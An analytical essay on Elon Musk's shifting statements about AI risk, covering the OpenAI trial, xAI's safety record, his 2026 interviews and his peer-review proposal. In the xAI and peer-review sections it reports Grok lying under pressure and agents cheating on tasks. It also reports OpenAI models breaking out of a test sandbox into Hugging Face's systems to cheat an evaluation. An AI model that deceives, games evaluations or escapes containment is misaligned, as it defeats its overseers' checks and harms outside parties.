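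Savitt asked why Musk had not founded another nonprofit since 2018. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk replied that he thought OpenAI was his nonprofit, "but they stole it". This doesn't explain why he chose a business the second time. Someone who thought the profit motive might kill everyone would have good reason to found another nonprofit with tighter legal safeguards. The obvious explanation is that a nonprofit could not have raised the money to compete, which is the reason OpenAI gave for its own change. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit that also commits itself to a social purpose, and OpenAI's new for-profit company now has that status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped it by May 2024.

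Two other parts of the cross-examination bear on whether Musk sued out of self-interest. In February 2025 he and several for-profit investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets, and Savitt implied that the group would have run them as a business. Savitt also showed that in 2017, while Musk sat on OpenAI's board, he helped recruit the OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy to Tesla and told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff. Musk replied that people should be free to work where they want. They should, but a director who helps his other companies hire away a nonprofit's staff is not putting the nonprofit first.

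### The judge's remark and the verdict

On the morning of 30 April, before the jury came in, the lawyers argued over whether Musk's expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, could talk about human extinction. Musk's lawyer, Molo, wanted him to. "We all could die," he told Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The judge said she thought it was "ironic that your client, despite these risks, is creating a company" in the same field, as quoted by Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues in *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony*. She added that plenty of people would not want to put the future of humanity in Musk's hands. She then barred the subject because the case was about a charitable trust, not AI safety.

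Musk's critics liked the remark, but it was an aside to lawyers and decided nothing. Molo also had a fair point. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), he argued that it was ironic to keep the jury from hearing about the risks when OpenAI presents itself as a company trying to prevent them.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, along with the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduced the verdict form, which shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk had sued to help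 xAI. Savitt said afterwards that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", which overstates what the jurors decided.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling from that court has been reported. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle on appeal, because when the deadline passed was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), a law professor said that an advisory verdict technically has no standing with a higher court, though it may make the outcome look more legitimate.

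In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to its GPT-3 model, Musk posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He did not sue for more than three years, and by then he had a competing company, which made the timing favorable to OpenAI's case. Musk said Altman had reassured him in the meantime. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 also gave him a new grievance at about the time he was starting xAI, so the dates alone can't establish whether he sued because of the grievance or the competition.

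### xAI by the same standard

Since Musk accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, comparing it with xAI is fair. Musk's side failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the case, but the trial barely touched on the comparison.

xAI had promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework for managing severe risks. It released a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline in May for a revised version, and published one that August. The August framework covered malicious use, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control. For loss of control, xAI relied largely on MASK, a test of how often a model lies when it is under pressure to do so. xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half the cases. Grok 4, by xAI's own figures, lied in 43 percent. A company that expects AI to outthink humanity would presumably want a model that was honest more often than that.

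xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Both worked for competitors, and Marks admitted that the other big labs had problems with their own releases. But he said that they at least did some safety assessment before release and documented their findings. xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. After the criticism, xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, and it has issued cards for later models too.

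The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also grades AI companies on safety. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of outside experts gave xAI a D, and OpenAI and Anthropic each a C+. The institute has taken money from the Musk Foundation, so bias against Musk probably doesn't explain xAI's grade. No company, including OpenAI, scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

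Grok's best-known failures are in the text and images it produces. On 8 July 2025, the day before Grok 4's release, its account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologized for "horrific behavior", blamed a change to the bot's instructions that had been live for sixteen hours, and said it had removed the faulty instructions.

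Around the turn of 2026, X users had Grok digitally undress photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. At the trial, Savitt suggested that Grok had been trained on racist and sexist material, and Musk answered that reading such things doesn't make you racist or sexist.

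These failures did serious harm to people, but they are weak evidence about extinction, because whether a chatbot is offensive has little bearing on whether it could threaten civilization. In the image scandal, the system mostly did what its users asked, so the scandal is better evidence of what xAI was willing to allow than of its ability to control a powerful AI. The antisemitic posts are a little more relevant. If xAI's explanation is right, a few lines of text drastically changed its bot's behavior, and the company put them live without catching the problem. The same sort of mistake at a lab with more dangerous models could do far more harm.

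Tests of how AI agents behave when left to do a job come closer to what Musk fears. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheated on tasks in the company's own tests. Across 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 percent, the lowest rate, according to the tracker and a December 2026 report on it by the Chinese financial site East Money. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, in 62.8 percent of runs.

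In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI, which Musk told a jury could not be safe, did much better than his own company, xAI. An agent that cheats on a task is pursuing a goal by means its developers didn't intend, which is a small version of the problem Musk has warned about since 2014. But cheating is far less serious than trying to take over, and a strong model that cheats rarely may be more dangerous than a weak one that cheats all the time.

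## Musk's statements in 2026: building first and slowing down

Two months after the verdict, Musk sounded far less worried about AI than he had in court. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, interviewed him at a Tesla factory in Texas on 20 July 2026, and the magazine published the interview three days later. In the transcript, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he guesses that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He says humans are unlikely to be in control in ten, much as nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of people. He calls the progress "inexorable" and says his philosophy is now "let's enjoy the ride".

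When Minton Beddoes reminded Musk of the pause letter, he replied, as he had at the trial, that he was only one of many people who signed it. He added that at times he thought "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", since he expected AI to make everyone rich.

Musk had said since 2023 that a pause would be futile, which is compatible with wanting one. His doubt that anyone *should* stop AI is new, and it is hard to reconcile with having asked for a pause. He hedged it with a "perhaps", but his reason for it is weak. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up, he answered, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it". That answer assumes AI can't be stopped, so it gives no reason to doubt that anyone should stop it.

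With a real stop button, people could pause AI for a year and then resume, which would delay abundance but not prevent it. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths even if AI were going to end all death. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. For the harm of delay to outweigh the benefit, a year of safety work would have to reduce the risk by less than that, and Musk didn't say he believes this.

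The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that Musk's optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". SpaceX had just sold shares to the public, and Minton Beddoes said that, judging by its prospectus, the company seemed to expect most of its revenue to come from AI. But Musk had already said a year earlier that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity and that he wanted to be around to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

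Musk acknowledged his own part in the race. He had helped found OpenAI, Anthropic had split off from it, and the result was faster AI, which he said "wasn't really my intention". He concluded that one could be sad about this or "join the club". Since he had already sped up the race by entering it once, he had some reason to expect the same result from entering it again.

### His estimates of the danger

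Musk has often put a number on the risk. The earliest figure below comes from a conference in March 2024, where he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, according to Business Insider. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz repeated a later one on television in September 2026. The most recent entry comes from Musk's interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which 钛媒体 published in Chinese translation as *马斯克最新访谈*.

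| Date | Occasion | Chance of disaster | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | About 10 or 20 percent | Business Insider |
| October 2024 | Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh (by video) | 10 to 20 percent | Musk's remarks by video link |
| 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | 10 to 20 percent, within 5 to 10 years | TMZ |
| July 2026 | Interview with Minton Beddoes | "Not zero" | The Economist |
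| October 2026 | Interview with Isaacson | Some chance, no figure | 钛媒体 |

(TMZ dates the Cruz podcast to January, but Minton Beddoes placed it in 2025.)

Musk's estimate of the risk from AI hardly changed until July 2026, when he stopped giving one. Minton Beddoes asked him directly whether he still put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, and he talked about the heat death of the universe. According to a summary attached to another transcript, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he stood by the figure, but only Minton Beddoes mentions it in the transcript. In September he joked that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026).

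Musk also said "not zero" to Rishi Sunak in 2023. The phrase is compatible with a 20 percent chance of extinction, but few people would describe a chance that high that way. Either he had lowered his estimate without explaining why, or he had kept it and chosen milder words. He told Minton Beddoes that he can go "from exhilaration to terror" within a day, which suggests that the tone of any one interview doesn't reliably show what he believes.

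### Peer review of models

Musk described his main practical proposal of 2026 in the same interview. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. It would test models before release, and the testing would be voluntary at first, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Musk publicly endorsed the idea, as Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* noted, but he told Minton Beddoes that he had suggested something quicker to Hassabis.

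Under Musk's plan, the leading labs would hold a call every week or every few weeks to discuss safety and security. When one of them was about to release a model well beyond anything that existed, its competitors would get a week or two to test it over the internet, without receiving a copy. If they found something dangerous, the developer would be expected to fix it. If the developer refused, the competitors would alert the American or Chinese government, which could restrict the release.

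Musk said this had in effect just happened with Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. He said Amazon, rather than anyone in government, spotted the model's cybersecurity risks and called the White House.

The plan has some advantages over the government referee he asked for in 2023. The testers would understand the technology, and the labs could start without waiting for a new agency. It also covers Chinese labs, which no American regulator could. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September, he repeated the proposal and named Meta and the leading Chinese developers among those who should take part, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). But *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts thought the following week's meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping was unlikely to produce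 a sweeping deal.

Musk argued that competitors would be eager to point out each other's faults and so would "keep each other honest". That eagerness is part of the problem, because a lab that can delay a rival's launch by raising an alarm will be tempted to raise false ones. Labs that review each other repeatedly might also go easy on each other, since each will soon need a favorable review itself. Minton Beddoes asked whether Sam Altman would fear that Musk would steal his ideas. Musk said the labs would only be testing, but a week of a model's answers is useful for training an imitation, and the lab furthest behind would gain the most from that.

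Musk compared his plan to the film ratings of the Motion Picture Association, an industry group. But those ratings come from parents outside the industry, not from rival studios, so the comparison supports independent evaluators more than peer review. Studios can also release a film without a rating, and Musk's reviewers would likewise have no power to stop a release. They could only ask a government to act.

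The plan may also start too late, because a review that begins a week before release would not prevent damage that a model does while its developer is still testing it. The day after the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on an internal evaluation, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

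This plan is a partial retreat from the referee Musk had asked for, because government would now step in only as a last resort. He did say that the plan could "evolve to more than that over time", and he also supported Hassabis's body. But in July he argued that someone in government without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was safe to release. That objection applies equally to the referee, unless it hired people with that knowledge.

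### The argument for building it first

SpaceX bought Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, for $60 billion. At Musk's first meeting with its whole staff, in August, he reportedly said that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. The Information first reported the remarks, and *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relayed them without quoting Musk directly, so his exact reasoning is uncertain.

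Landymore thought the argument made "zero sense", and he is right about the argument as it was reported. If humans will lose control of AI whoever builds it, and the result will be the same, humanity doesn't benefit from SpaceX building it first, and SpaceX only earns the profits until control is lost.

The argument also depends on the builder shaping what the AI values. Parents can influence what kind of adults their children become, even though they can't control them as adults. If AI is similar, it could matter a great deal who builds it, even if nobody controls it later.

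Musk has supplied this premise in two interviews, and the August argument is coherent when read with them. In July he said that it would be vanity to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself, but that people should try to make sure it "has good values" and "cares about humanity". In October he told Isaacson that he could only be a participant or a spectator, and that participating might give him a chance to steer AI toward good.

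The argument for building first still depends on SpaceX being better at giving an AI good values than whoever would otherwise win. Musk's statements make that hard to argue. In July he said that Anthropic was the leader, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "a very principled person", and that nobody he had met there had set off his "evil detector". He has a reason to want to beat OpenAI, because he distrusts Altman, but he has given much less reason to want to beat Anthropic, and SpaceX's safety record is not a reason either.

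Being first also has to be worth the risk of rushing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current leader has an 85 percent chance of building an AI with good values, and that SpaceX would have a 90 percent chance if it took its time. If cutting corners to get ahead lowers SpaceX's chance to 80 percent, the world is better off if SpaceX stays behind. Other companies could also overtake SpaceX later. Musk thinks there is a "good chance" that Chinese companies will lead at some point, and their AI would have whatever values they gave it. SpaceX's head start would matter only if its AI could somehow influence or restrain later ones.

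Musk's view of how to give an AI good values has barely changed since 2023. He thinks it should seek the truth and be curious. But he also told Isaacson that an AI up to a million times smarter than people probably wouldn't care about us, and might leave us alone as we leave chimpanzees in the jungle. If he expects that indifference no matter who builds the AI, he can't hold the premise that the August argument needs.

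### "Dario is right"

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and accused the heads of AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Musk first called the resignation a "psy op", then said he had long been warning about AI himself. His first response was odd, since Coxon was repeating Musk's own warning, but Musk could consistently have doubted Coxon's motives while sharing his fear.

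On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should slow the improvement of their models, though not halt it, so that they have time to evaluate each one properly before the next. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he was most worried about AI that improves itself faster than companies can learn to control it, and that he cited the attack on Hugging Face. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside the leading labs with the same access as employees, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and eventually a global agreement that included China.

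Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman wrote that OpenAI "will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk's entire response was "Dario is right."

Several outlets took this to mean that three rival chief executives had called for a slowdown, but Musk may have meant less. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) that he later clarified that he agreed with Amodei about the seriousness of the risk, but not with the entire plan for slowing down and regulating AI. No other outlet seems to have reported the clarification, but it fits his conduct. If it is accurate, Musk never endorsed the slowdown and did not break a promise by carrying on, and his three words are weak evidence of whether he would accept limits on SpaceX. If he did mean to endorse a slowdown, he had moved in under eight weeks from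 doubting that anyone should press a stop button to wanting the whole industry to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face came to light in between and would have been a good reason to change his mind, but he didn't cite it.

Two days later, at All-In, Musk criticized the other labs. He said people should believe OpenAI and Anthropic when they call their models extremely dangerous, but found it absurd that they would put the chance of destroying humanity at 10 percent and then ask investors how many shares they wanted. The criticism had some force against Anthropic, which was planning to go public, but less against OpenAI, because Altman had recently ruled out a share sale in 2026, citing safety as one reason. It applied at least as well to Musk, since he had put the danger at 10 to 20 percent and SpaceX had already sold its shares.

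### What SpaceX did afterwards

President Trump immediately rejected the slowdown and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September, Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, accused Musk and Altman of cowardice for not defending their position, and said that Musk had given up nothing by saying his three words.

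The charge of silence isn't quite fair to Musk, who spoke about the dangers of AI to a large audience on the day of Trump's attack, though he promoted peer review rather than Amodei's slowdown. Grech is right, however, that Musk took on no obligation. His post didn't commit SpaceX to anything, while Amodei's company had agreed to let outsiders in and Altman had said that his would.

There is also no public sign that SpaceX slowed its training, and Musk didn't sound in October as if he was easing off. He told Isaacson that taking part in AI was much more interesting than watching. He also said that he had neglected xAI in its early years and had been giving it proper attention for only a little over a year, according to 钛媒体.

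Musk has a good reply to the complaint about training. Agreeing that everyone should slow down together does not oblige one company to slow down alone. The same reasoning applies to his call for a pause in 2023 while he was building xAI, and Anthropic and OpenAI can make the same excuse. Fortune (2026) cited experts who thought that no single lab could credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reported a widespread fear of handing the lead to China.

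The reply doesn't apply to embedded evaluators, because a lab can give outsiders access without waiting for anyone else, as Anthropic did. Hosting evaluators might slow a lab down and reduce its secrecy, but it would set the lab back far less than halting a training run. Musk may prefer peer review, but a lab can use both, and embedded evaluators could catch failures during testing that peer review would miss.

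The journalist Judd Legum raised the question of self-interest in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (September 2026). SpaceX sells computing capacity to Anthropic, which gave Musk a commercial reason to be pleasant about Amodei, and writing "Dario is right" was an easy way to do that. But the sale also gives him a reason to oppose a real slowdown, since a customer that trains less needs less computing capacity. SpaceX is also behind the leading labs, so a slowdown that bound only them would help it catch up, while one that slowed every lab equally would keep it behind. Musk didn't say which kind he wanted, so his interests don't show why he wrote the post.

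Critics have now called both Musk's warnings and his optimism self-serving. Each accusation may be right in its own case, but a critic who makes both should say what Musk could have said that would count in his favor.

Musk's handling of peer review is easier to judge, because it was his own idea and he could have started it by himself. SpaceX could have offered its competitors a week with an unreleased Grok. It could also have joined the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats, though not unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that xAI was not a member as of July. That month, Musk told Minton Beddoes that the labs should set up peer review "immediately" and that six months was a long time. He said he would talk to Amodei about it, and was even willing to talk to Altman for the good of the world. In late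 October, according to 钛媒体's translation, he was still thinking about raising it with Anthropic, and said that things with Altman had become too bad for them to talk.
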